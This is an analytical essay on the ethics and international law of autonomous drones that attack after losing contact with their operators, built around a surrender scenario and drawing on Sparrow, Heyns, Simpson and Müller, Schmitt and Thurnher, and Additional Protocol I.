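Suppose an army sends a drone to search a stretch of countryside and attack enemy soldiers and their trucks. Jamming cuts the drone's link to its operator, and twenty minutes later its camera picks up six men in uniform beside a truck. Their rifles are on the ground and two have their hands up. They may be surrendering or lifting a tarpaulin. The software recognises soldiers and trucks, but its makers gave it no category for surrender.

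Two variations on this case separate the possible objections. A pilot might have locked the drone onto the truck before the link failed, so that a person chose the target but cannot react when the men raise their hands. Or the army might allow the drone to attack only vehicles, and it would then attack the truck whether or not the men were in it.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses a similar case with a far more capable machine. An aircraft run by advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It makes no mistake about what they are doing. It has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom a court should try for this war crime, and argues as follows:

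1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for them, because a machine that learns and makes its own choices will do things they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot either, because orders influence such a machine without determining what it does.
4. The machine cannot, because answering for a crime means being open to punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer.
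5. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow defends his starting point in two ways. He writes that killing people when nobody will answer for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His second, practical reason is that courts cannot enforce the laws of war if they have nobody to prosecute. He accepts that no one is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find a responsible person.

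The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages or giving it electric shocks, but thinks neither would count as punishment unless the robot really suffered. If it did, it would be a moral person whose death mattered as much as a human soldier's, so sending it to war in the soldier's place would save no lives overall.

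The claim about the commander is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon's autonomy means only that it sometimes hits the wrong people, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the commander is responsible for where the shells land. He thinks holding the commander responsible becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot be held responsible for them.

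Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the resulting deaths. An adult who lets a learner drive alone is negligent because the learner is not yet competent. Similarly, a machine's limited competence increases the responsibility of the people who deploy it.

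This reply works well for the drone in the surrender case. Suppose the commander knew that its software could not recognise surrender and sent it anyway to a sector where enemy soldiers were giving up. The deaths of the six men would then be a foreseeable result of that choice, and someone could ask the commander why the drone had to search there, on that day, with that software. *Warfare* likewise suggests that the person who activates a weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon. (Whether a court could convict the commander is a separate, legal question.)

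The reply holds only if the commander accepted the actual risk. If the makers reported that the software misses 2% of surrenders, but it misses 30% at dusk, a commander who launched the weapon at dusk imposed a much larger risk than he accepted. Much of the responsibility then moves to whoever supplied the figure or approved the weapon without checking that figure. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, worried in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that nobody may be accountable for such a weapon because so many people contribute to it. One remedy he mentions is to require armies to assign responsibility before they use the weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes written directives for this purpose, modelled on the ones patients sign about their future medical care.

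### How much error is tolerable

Even when everyone's duties are assigned in advance, some wrongful deaths may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller accept this and give the example of a town that builds a bridge to withstand reasonable loads and floods, only for a once-in-300-years flood to destroy it. If the builders met the right standard, nobody is to blame. Similarly, they argue that if it is acceptable for one in 1,000 patients taking the malaria drug mefloquine to have hallucinations, a single case does not show that the manufacturer did wrong, although the manufacturer may still owe the patient compensation. They call the reliability that a system ought to achieve its tolerance level.

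They set two conditions for autonomous weapons. Enemy civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. A weapon that met both conditions might still kill, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants without anyone being to blame.

The first condition compares the weapon with a human army that would attack anyway, but sometimes the alternative is no attack. An autonomous drone may be able to search for targets behind a wide belt of jamming, where no piloted drone could. If the army would otherwise leave that area alone, the villagers there gain nothing from the drone's accuracy. Heyns makes the same point about whole wars in his UN report, arguing that where the public would not support sending troops, the alternative to unmanned weapons may be to use no force at all. Simpson and Müller call it a serious worry that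 such weapons make war too easy, and they present their conditions as necessary rather than sufficient.

The conditions also leave out the soldiers in the surrender case. For simplicity, Simpson and Müller assume that combatants have no complaint against being killed, and say that readers with a different view of who may be attacked can adjust the argument. Adjusting it to protect surrendering soldiers changes the result. Suppose that over a campaign human crews would wrongly kill 30 civilians and 5 surrendering soldiers, while drones doing the same work would kill 10 civilians and 20 surrendering soldiers. Total wrongful deaths would fall from 35 to 30, but deaths of surrendering soldiers would rise from 5 to 20.

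Simpson and Müller reject trade-offs of this kind. They object to a policy that cuts a population's expected deaths from 40 to 11 but leaves a million people at five times their original risk, because those people bear the added risk to make everyone else safer. By the same reasoning, a drone that cannot recognise surrender should not search for soldiers where surrenders are likely, even if it spares civilians.

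Sparrow objects to machines that choose their targets for reasons of their own, based on something like beliefs and desires that they can revise. No drone in Ukraine is known to come close to this. He does not object to the lack of a link to a human operator in itself. He expects armies to give up human supervision partly because the link is an obvious weak point, and he thinks "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Human Rights Watch nevertheless relied on his argument in its 2012 case against killer robots, according to Simpson and Müller. The argument applies to attacks on people and equipment alike, except that the question of responsibility for a death arises only if somebody dies.

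Sparrow's brief remark about mines is more relevant to existing drones. He suggests that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. This objection concerns how victims are chosen, and it applies even to very simple machines.

### Dignity

Heyns developed this complaint into a case against letting any machine decide to kill. It is usually called the dignity argument, although that word does not appear in the part of the UN report that makes it. In steps, it runs:

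1. A human being has to decide to use lethal force, and in doing so take on the moral cost of each life lost.
2. Machines cannot do this, because they lack morality and are not mortal themselves.
3. When an autonomous weapon picks a target, the machine makes the decision.
4. So using one is wrong, even if it obeys the law and saves lives on average.

Heyns regards this argument as overriding if it is correct, and it protects enemy fighters as well as civilians. He draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the laws of war implicitly require a human to make the decision to use lethal force. Asaro considers an automated decision inherently arbitrary, along with every death that results from it. In a 2012 passage that Devitt quotes, Asaro says the person deciding must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable.

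The obvious objection is that shells, mines and missiles understand nothing about life either. A defender of the argument can answer that the gunner chooses the shell's target and understands what killing means. That answer also covers a missile fired at a chosen aircraft and the variation in which a pilot locked onto the truck. It does not cover a mine, which explodes under whoever steps on it, but Heyns also condemns mines and says that this concern was among the reasons for banning them.

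Unobserved artillery fire is a harder case for the argument that whoever decides to kill must weigh each life. Gunners often shell a wood or a trench line because enemy soldiers are probably there, without having seen any of them. The argument's weak point is the phrase "each life". If it means every individual separately, the argument rules out such shelling and much of ordinary warfare, though few critics of autonomous weapons say that this shelling is wrong. If it is enough to weigh the lives that an attack on the area will probably take, an officer who sends a drone to search a bounded area can do the same, and the argument may allow the launch.

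Unlike the shell, the drone has a camera, and it has recorded the six men's raised hands. That sight would make most people hesitate, but the software continues the attack because nobody designed it to respond. Heyns objects that delegating the decision "precludes a moment of deliberation in those cases where it may be feasible". Nobody can deliberate over a shell in flight, but a drone that can circle for ten minutes could at least have left the decision open by waiting for the link to return or giving up the attack.

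Simpson and Müller expect the horror behind the argument to fade. They point out that shoppers resisted self-checkout tills and then got used to them, and that only people nostalgic for medieval chivalry still think artillery is a disrespectful way to kill. They also follow the philosopher Thomas Nagel in holding that what counts as an insult depends partly on convention. They may be right about how people will react, but people also get used to things that are wrong, so predicting that the horror will fade does little to show that it is mistaken.

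A better test is to ask what the six men would want. Suppose human soldiers would shoot them in 20% of such encounters and the drone would shoot them in 10%. Most of the men would presumably prefer to meet the drone, and it would be strange to refuse them the lower risk for the sake of their own dignity. Simpson and Müller compare the horror of death by robot to some shoppers' willingness to pay a higher price as long as none of it is tax. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that dignity limits what others may do to a person, whatever that person prefers, but this answer becomes less attractive as the gap in risk grows.

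The argument is against machines choosing to attack people. It doesn't apply if a person chose the target before the link was lost, or if a drone destroys an empty truck or an incoming missile. But most military vehicles have people in them. A rule that allows drones to attack only vehicles would still let software decide whether to kill the six men once they climbed into the back of the truck.

### Moral judgment and the right reasons

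Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, try to put firmer philosophy behind the widespread dislike of these weapons. They offer two objections. One concerns moral judgment:

1. Deciding whom to kill in war requires moral judgment.
2. No set of rules can capture moral judgment.
3. A machine can only follow rules, so it cannot make the decision properly.

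The other would apply even to a machine that always attacked the same people a good soldier would:

1. A person who kills in war ought to do it for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for the right reasons.
3. So it is wrong to leave killing to a machine, even one that never hits the wrong person.

The difficulty of recognising surrender makes the first objection attractive. Soldiers may surrender by raising their hands, waving a shirt, lying face down or walking slowly towards the other side. A badly wounded soldier may be unable to do any of these, and someone waving may be signalling to his own artillery. A programmer who tried to list every gesture of surrender would miss some. Heyns also expected robots to have difficulty recognising when soldiers were surrendering or were too badly wounded to fight.

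However, a designer does not have to capture all of morality to make a drone break off an attack whenever anyone in view might be surrendering. The designer does not have to list gestures either, since recognition software learns from examples. A cautious rule does make the drone less effective. Suppose a drone meets 1,000 groups of soldiers, 20 of which are surrendering. If its software recognises 90% of real surrenders and wrongly classifies 10% of the other groups as surrendering, it spares 18 surrendering groups, attacks two, and abandons 98 attacks it could properly have made.

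Those 98 lost attacks give the army a reason to loosen the rule. Enemy soldiers who learn that raised hands turn the drones away will exploit the rule by raising their hands and then going back to fighting. A pilot would face the same trick, but could watch the men for longer, see whether they picked up their rifles and remember what happened last time. Designers could give software some of these abilities. Until they do, any rule simple enough to program will either be easy to abuse or make the drones attack too readily.

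The second objection is harder to connect to any effect on people. A soldier who holds his fire because he wants the truck undamaged has a poor reason for sparing the six men, but nobody would rather he had shot them. It is also natural to look for the reasons in the people who launched the weapon, as we do with the crew that fires a torpedo. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both objections and Sparrow's, and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally wrong in principle.

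But the crew's reasons can go out of date. The officer who launched the drone had a good reason to attack soldiers in that area because they were fighting. If the six men have given up, that reason no longer applies to them, and nobody is in a position to notice. The objection is most convincing in this form, where the fault is acting on an outdated reason rather than the machine's lack of inner motives.

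Both objections are to a machine choosing its target, so they would also apply to a machine with a perfect link to its operator if the operator let it choose. They matter most for attacks on people. Shooting down missiles seldom requires moral judgment, but a machine that attacks tanks will sometimes encounter a crew that is surrendering.

### Mercy

The duty not to attack soldiers who have surrendered leaves little room for mercy, which begins where a soldier is allowed to kill and chooses not to. If the six men have not surrendered but are plainly lost and terrified, a pilot may turn the drone away and look for another target. Heyns worries about losing this. Soldiers can be depraved, he writes, but some rise above what the rules demand and show grace and compassion. His argument in the UN report can be put in three steps:

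1. People in war sometimes do better than the minimum that the rules require.
2. Designers will build machines to meet that minimum, and the machines cannot rise above it.
3. So replacing soldiers with machines removes a source of restraint, even if the machines never break a rule.

The second step is the weakest, because designers can build a machine to a higher standard than the law requires. For example, an army could forbid its drones to attack anyone who is running away, though the law often allows such attacks. But designers cannot program an exception they have not thought of. A pilot who sees one fleeing man carrying another on his back can decide on the spot that it would be wrong to kill them.

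The main reply is that human control also allows cruelty. A pilot who is free to spare a lawful target is also free to kill men who have their hands up. Heyns himself lists revenge, panic, spite and prejudice as human failings that robots would not share, and adds that robots do not rape. Whether the world would be better without both the mercy and the cruelty depends on how common each is, and nobody has a good count. Mercy is harder to count because investigators sometimes find evidence of a massacre, but a pilot who flies on without firing leaves none.

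Mercy also requires somebody to see the victim. Human mortar crews firing at a map reference a few kilometres away cannot spare a man they don't know is there. The argument from mercy therefore supports giving people a clear view of the target and time to act on what they see, not just including a person somewhere in the process.

For this reason, mercy is the only argument here that counts against the lack of a link itself. If the men raise their hands after a pilot has locked onto the truck, he can turn the drone away if the link works but not if it is lost, even though he chose the target. The same is true of every missile that nobody can divert, so mercy is a poor basis for banning weapons without links. It does give armies a reason to keep a link when they can, and to let the drone abandon an attack when they can't. The argument also applies to attacks on vehicles whenever someone is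 inside.

### The case that machines would kill fewer people wrongly

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin draws the opposite lesson from human cruelty. His position, as Simpson and Müller and Heyns report it, comes to this:

1. Soldiers kill people they should spare partly out of fear, anger and the need to protect themselves.
2. Machines have no such feelings, and can take more risks before they fire.
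3. In other respects, engineers can make machines follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do.
4. So machines could kill fewer people wrongly, and using them would then be justified.

Arkin has proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots, a software component that would block any attack the rules forbid. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) goes further and argues that states would have a duty to use autonomous weapons that followed the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled system, such as a drone. It says the weapons would have to handle surrender, among other things. Another reason it gives for using them is that fewer young soldiers would bear the psychological and moral burden of killing.

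Human conduct in war certainly leaves room for improvement. *Warfare* states that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent "combatant", presumably an error for "non-combatant". It cites no source for these figures at that point, so they can serve as little more than a warning. Even accurate figures would show only that people fall short, not that a machine would do better.

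Fear is a weaker explanation for shooting in the surrender case than it is for infantry. A soldier who meets six men at close range may shoot because one of them might be reaching for a grenade. Heyns describes a robot that could instead move closer and fire only if fired upon. But a drone pilot several kilometres away is safe from the grenade. Remote control has already removed much of the fear that Arkin wants to remove, so replacing the pilot with software removes only the emotions that remain, such as anger and the pilot's fear of attacks on his own position.

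A loitering munition cannot return fire either, because it destroys itself in its only attack. But it can hold off and crash in an empty field if doubt remains. The army then loses a drone worth perhaps a few hundred dollars, whereas an infantryman who waits may lose his life. This advantage helps the six men only if the army has programmed the software to sacrifice drones in cases of doubt.

The question is then whether software can apply the rules as well as people can. Simpson and Müller observe that scientists in this debate mostly justify or assert their own best estimates. Arkin expects the risk to civilians to fall, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects it to rise.

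Evidence for Arkin's argument would have to compare software and people in the same situations. A count of civilians killed in drone strikes would not be enough, because armies may send autonomous drones to places with fewer civilians. Investigators would need to know how many surrendering soldiers and civilians each kind of weapon encountered, and how many of them it attacked. An army could run much of the test for surrender without a war. Actors could surrender to unarmed drones in many ways, in good and bad light, while others pretended to surrender or just waved. Human pilots would judge the same footage.

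Such a test would have to be large. If the software made no mistakes in 60 staged surrenders, testers could be 95% confident only that its true error rate was below about 5%. To show a rate below 1%, they would need about 300 staged surrenders without a mistake, and the result would apply only to surrenders like the ones they staged.

There seems to be no public evidence of this kind, from the battlefield or from trials. The Ukrainian hit rates measure how often drones reach their targets, not how often those targets were people who should have been spared. The Russian V2U is the most likely source of field experience with software that selects targets. Heyns hoped that robots would leave a digital trail that made their actions easier to examine than soldiers', but a V2U without a modem leaves hardly any trail.

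A test of the software alone would also be incomplete. Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, objects that the common worry about weapons wrongly attacking people who are out of the fight is based only on how reliable the machines are. A drone running the same software endangers surrendering soldiers much less when a commander sends it against a supply column than when he sends it after a collapsing army.

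Even convincing results would not show that software should replace a pilot who has a working link. Software that recognised surrender better than people do could warn the pilot, who could then catch some of its remaining mistakes. Arkin's argument matters most when the link is down. The software should then be compared with what the army would otherwise do, which may be to shell the road or to leave the six men alone.

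His argument is most likely to hold for attacks on equipment that software can recognise reliably. In 2015 Simpson and Müller thought that within a decade autonomous weapons might tell armoured vehicles and artillery from ordinary vehicles by their heat and shape, and they suggested using such weapons against Russian armour crossing into eastern Ukraine. Sparrow has since accepted part of this case. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argues that using autonomous weapons against infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical, but that the usual criticisms do not rule out tightly limited roles against particular kinds of target.

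## What the law of armed conflict requires once a weapon is out of contact

Existing law limits what an army may do with a weapon it cannot contact, although none of the main rules mentions control links or autonomy. The most important rules are in *Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but the United States, Israel and Turkey, which all make weapons of this kind, are not.

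Customary law fills most of this gap. It consists of practices that states generally follow and accept as legally binding. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) say in *Out of the Loop* that most of the Protocol's rules on attacks are also customary law and therefore bind the United States. Both taught law at the US Naval War College, and their article defends autonomous weapons against calls for a ban.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

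The principle of distinction in Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against military targets. Under Article 51, an attacker whose weapon can be aimed at a military target must aim it at one. For example, Schmitt and Thurnher consider it clearly unlawful to use a weapon where airliners may be present if the sensors it needs to tell military from civilian aircraft are switched off.

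Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Schmitt and Thurnher take this to mean doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, so someone has to set that threshold as a number before launching an autonomous weapon. Article 41 separately protects soldiers who have surrendered. If the six men beside the truck were surrendering, attacking them would be unlawful even though they were in uniform.

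The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule concerns what the attacker could reasonably expect. If a commander expects five civilian deaths but an unforeseeable accident kills fifteen people, the attack was still proportionate as long as five deaths would not have been excessive.

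The military advantage of an attack depends on the state of the war. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attack on a command post that will probably kill five civilians yields a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Software can estimate how many people a blast will reach, since armed forces already have a standard method for this, but judging the command post's military value is much harder to program. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a commander could set a limit beforehand, such as one civilian death for each enemy tank during heavy fighting. If the weapon has no link, nobody can change that limit after launch. If the enemy army starts to collapse an hour into the flight, destroying a tank brings less advantage, but the weapon will still attack one even if the strike is expected to kill a civilian.

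Under Article 57, which covers precautions, attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces advised pilots to approach city bridges from a direction that would probably make stray bombs land in the river rather than on housing.

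### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) is the rule that bears most directly on a lost link. It provides that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC, reads this as a personal duty on every member of the armed forces who, during an operation, learns something the planners did not know.

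He gives two examples from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. In one, planners who had already attacked a convoy began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft took a closer look, and called it off when the crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones. In the other, a pilot had already launched his weapon at a radar when he noticed a church nearby. He was able to steer the weapon into some woods only because he was still guiding it.

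Article 57 does not state what the duty requires when nobody can do what that pilot did, and lawyers can read it in two ways.

On the narrower reading, the duty binds only people who can act on what they learn. A gunner who sees a bus drive up after he has fired cannot call the shell back, and hardly anyone thinks this makes artillery unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher seem to take this view. They write that commanders who send a weapon into an area with heavy jamming should recognise that launch will probably be their last chance to make the judgments the law requires, but they do not suggest that this makes the launch unlawful.

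Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that machines may one day perform it at least as well. If he is right, software that breaks off an attack when it detects a red cross on a roof fulfils the duty to cancel, and losing the link to the operator may not matter much.

The broader reading forbids an army to give up the ability to cancel an attack where it could feasibly keep it. Otherwise an army could avoid the duty to cancel by making sure it never learned of a reason to do so, and a drone without a camera link would be legally safer for its users than a drone with one. Quéguiner discusses a similar evasion, in which a tank driver with orders to fire at a bridge sees a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The driver may not carry on in "wilful blindness"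 on the assumption that the planners had allowed for them. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also works on the laws of war, holds that warring parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. DiNapoli quotes the British air chief marshal Brian Burridge, who expected "the human at the end of the delivery chain" to make the last assessment of proportionality.

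Sari (2026) supports part of the broader reading. He argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. He does not address the duty to cancel an attack, but his argument also implies that the attacker's duties continue after launch.

The wording of Article 57(2)(b) fits the narrower reading better. It sets out what must be done once the facts are apparent, but does not mention staying in a position to find them out. The broader reading has firmer support a few lines earlier, in the duty to take feasible precautions when choosing a weapon. Quéguiner argues that states need not buy the most precise weapons on the market, but must use the precise weapons they own where this is practically possible and would spare civilians. By the same reasoning, an army that has two types of drone and can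 recall only one of them should send the one it can recall, if the link is likely to work and would reduce the danger to civilians.

Schmitt and Thurnher accept nearly as much, holding that an army may use an autonomous weapon only if no other readily available weapon could achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. The two readings therefore often lead to the same decision. Where jamming is light, both would usually require the army to use a drone with a link. Where jamming cuts every link, keeping one is not feasible, so both would allow the army to launch an autonomous drone if the attack met the other rules.

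The two readings differ over links that might work and take little effort to maintain. Suppose an army's drones carry a small receiver that picks up recall orders on 60% of flights, and the crews leave it switched off to save a step before launch. Under the broader reading, this would breach the duty to cancel, since keeping the receiver on is plainly feasible. Under the narrower reading, it would not, although the crews might still have failed to take a feasible precaution. An army that never bought such receivers could defend that choice under either reading, because the law leaves most purchasing decisions to states.

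When jamming blocks the uplink but not the downlink, an operator may see a school bus stop beside the target but be unable to call off the attack. The article requires cancellation because the danger is apparent, but it would be unreasonable to punish the operator for failing to do the impossible. The legal question is whether whoever launched the drone should have expected to lose contact, as they usually should in a sector where jamming cuts links every day.

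### Why lawyers ask about time, area and target type

If nobody can cancel an attack, its lawfulness depends mostly on what the commander could expect at launch. In the earlier example, civilians enter the target area on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one arrives is about 63% during a two-hour search, but only about 2.5% during a three-minute flight.

These chances affect the proportionality assessment. Suppose each arrival is a car carrying four civilians, and the weapon would attack the first car it saw. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.1 for the short flight and 2.5 for the search. A military lorry might arrive first and be attacked instead, which would lower both numbers. A commander who hopes to destroy one lorry in either case would find the search much harder to justify.

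A larger area has a similar effect. If the weapon may attack anywhere in an area ten times as big, with equally busy roads, civilians arrive ten times as often, and the chance that at least one arrives within three minutes rises to 22%.

Choosing a type of target that is rarely confused with civilian objects can offset the added risk of a long search. Suppose the weapon homes on radar signals and would mistake only one in 50 arriving civilian vehicles for a target. The chance of a mistaken attack during a two-hour search is then about 2%, slightly less than during a three-minute flight by a weapon that attacks every vehicle. Civilians parked next to a real radar could still die, so the commander has to consider them even if the weapon would never select them.

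A bad estimate also matters less when the flight is short. If people start fleeing along the road and arrivals become four times as frequent as the commander thought, the chance of at least one arrival rises to about 10% over three minutes and 98% over two hours.

Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last programmed it. They mention studies of how people usually move around an area, which go out of date as habits change. Quéguiner adds that if time passes between the planning and the attack, the attacker has to update the information. Without a link to the weapon, an army can do this only until launch.

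The law sets no maximum probability of killing civilians. A 2.5% chance of killing a family might be acceptable in an attack on a missile launcher that is about to fire at a city, but unacceptable in an attack on an empty lorry.

### Whether the weapons are unlawful in themselves

Unlike Schmitt and Thurnher, Human Rights Watch concluded in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that fully autonomous weapons appeared unable to follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity, and it called for a ban. It argued that software could not judge people's intentions, which often show who is a fighter when nobody wears a uniform, and that no programmer could reproduce the human judgment proportionality requires.

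Schmitt and Thurnher reply that this confuses unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful whatever the target, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon even if someone uses it to murder a prisoner. Under Article 51(4), a weapon is also unlawful whatever the target if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects. Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert.

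Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that an army could lawfully use even a weapon unable to tell a tank from a bus against a tank formation in remote desert, and that a navy could launch one from a warship on the high seas, far from any shipping lane. The weapon would have to stay inside its area, and probably stop after a set time, since few places remain empty of civilians for long. They also accept that an autonomous weapon designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell civilians from combatants.

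The ICRC's position is closer to this than the public debate suggests. ICRC (2025) holds that existing law strictly constrains autonomous weapons and rules out certain types. ICRC (2026) includes among these any weapon that users cannot reliably direct at specific military objectives, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Schmitt and Thurnher apply essentially the same test. The ICRC is particularly concerned about software that keeps learning after activation, because users may be unable to understand, predict or explain what it does. It warns that weapons with such software could be indiscriminate by nature.

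The deeper disagreement is about who has to make the legal judgments. The ICRC argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions require the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgments about each context. Jensen replies that states have never agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting targets, and quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the law centres on people only because of its history. SIPRI (2023), a report by the Stockholm peace research institute, found that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to support and carry out parts of these judgments, but only within limits, partly because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

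Schmitt and Thurnher also object to holding machines to a higher standard than people. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. These cases are good evidence that human judgment fails under stress, but much weaker evidence that software would do better, because measuring whether an aircraft is climbing is far easier than working out who is aboard.

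Schmitt and Thurnher argue, more convincingly than their opponents, that such weapons are not all already unlawful. The Harpy has been in service for decades, and it would be odd if states had been breaking the law all that time without saying so. But the law is easier to satisfy in deserts and on open seas than near towns. In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher could write that no country was contemplating weapons that searched for targets without tight limits on the area or the type of target. If the Russian V2U does select vehicles for itself near Ukrainian towns, its lawfulness depends on limits that nobody outside the Russian forces has seen.

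### Reviewing a weapon before it is used

Article 36 requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher think customary law requires every state to review new weapons before using them, but they find no consensus on whether states must also review new tactics. American policy calls for two reviews of an autonomous weapon, one before formal development and one before fielding.

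Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They therefore seldom assess proportionality, which varies from attack to attack. For a weapon intended for use under heavy jamming, flying without a link is the normal use. A review that relied on trials with a good link and an attentive operator would not have assessed that use.

Testing is the main practical difficulty. Showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 faultless trials, as with the staged surrenders, and those trials cover only one set of conditions. Five kinds of light, four kinds of weather and six kinds of terrain make 120 combinations, and testing each one separately would take 36,000 trials. Testers will normally try some of the combinations and assume that the results hold for the rest. An enemy can also create a condition that no tester anticipated, as Russian crews did by painting stripes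 on their trucks.

If the software keeps learning after launch, it will attack using a version the lawyers did not approve. Freezing it before launch prevents this, but updates made after the review raise the same problem. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that any significant modification requires a new review. Even a seemingly minor change, such as teaching the software to recognise striped trucks, could alter how it classifies a delivery van with a striped awning. Reviewers can run each new version against a fixed set of test pictures, which would catch mistakes they already know about. If developers retrain the software every few weeks, a full review each time is unlikely, so lawyers will have to decide which changes count as significant.

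### The Martens clause

Some critics rely on a more general rule, the Martens clause, which first appeared in a Hague treaty of 1899. A version of it is in Article 1(2) of *Additional Protocol I*. In cases that no treaty covers, it protects civilians and combatants under custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch wants weapons reviews to apply the clause, and built much of its 2018 report *Heed the Call* on it. The ICRC also thinks reviewers should consider it. The International Court of Justice has called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology.

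Schmitt and Thurnher answer that the Martens clause applies only where treaties leave a gap. Because so many treaties now govern weapons, they argue, a weapon that complied with all of them and with customary law would almost never be unlawful under the clause alone.

The treaties regulate in detail whom an army may attack, but none of them states whether a human must choose the target, which is the concern of the dignity argument. Critics can fairly call this a gap, but it is harder to show how the Martens Clause fills it. There is no agreed measure of public conscience, and governments that have discussed the question for years still disagree. No court appears to have outlawed a weapon based on the clause alone. The clause gives campaigners a respectable legal reason to ask for a new rule, but it is weak evidence that the rule already exists.

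### What a prosecutor must prove against a commander

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that there was no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility for unlawful acts by fully autonomous weapons. This is the legal version of Sparrow's responsibility gap. Schmitt and Thurnher disagree, because a person still decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. In their view, someone who sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack. They would hold designers liable only for building a weapon specifically to commit war crimes.

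Proving such a case can be difficult. Suppose a commander orders a two-hour drone search for military lorries, and after forty minutes the drone destroys a bus full of civilians. A prosecutor could charge the commander with the attack, or with failing to control the subordinates who carried it out.

To convict a commander for the attack itself, the prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and the court's judges have interpreted knowledge of a consequence as awareness that it is virtually certain. A commander who knew there was a 63% chance of civilians arriving took a grave risk, but was not virtually certain of killing them. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians, so two courts might reach different verdicts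 on the same evidence. A conviction would be much more likely under either standard if the prosecutor could show the commander knew that the software regularly mistook buses for troop carriers and that buses used the road every hour.

The other charge relies on command responsibility. The prosecutor must show that subordinates under the commander's effective control committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known about it, and that he failed to prevent or punish it. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent. But a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, as Human Rights Watch pointed out in *Mind the Gap* (2015), so the prosecutor must show that a human subordinate committed one, such as an operator who deliberately set the search area over a market. If the operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

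Jensen and Sharp, writing for the Lieber Institute, argue that commanders cannot be held responsible when a weapon they have no means of switching off goes astray. That is reasonable if the accusation is that the commander failed to step in, but it should not excuse the decision to launch, at least when the commander knew beforehand that jamming would cut the link. If the commander had a map of enemy jammers, it would help a prosecutor show that he knew nobody could correct a mistake.

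A weapon without a link may leave no video, so the prosecutor would depend heavily on records from before the launch. These include the time limit and search area in the mission file, the test reports, the legal review, and whatever the commander had been told about traffic on the road. If an army keeps none of these records, its commanders will be very hard to convict.

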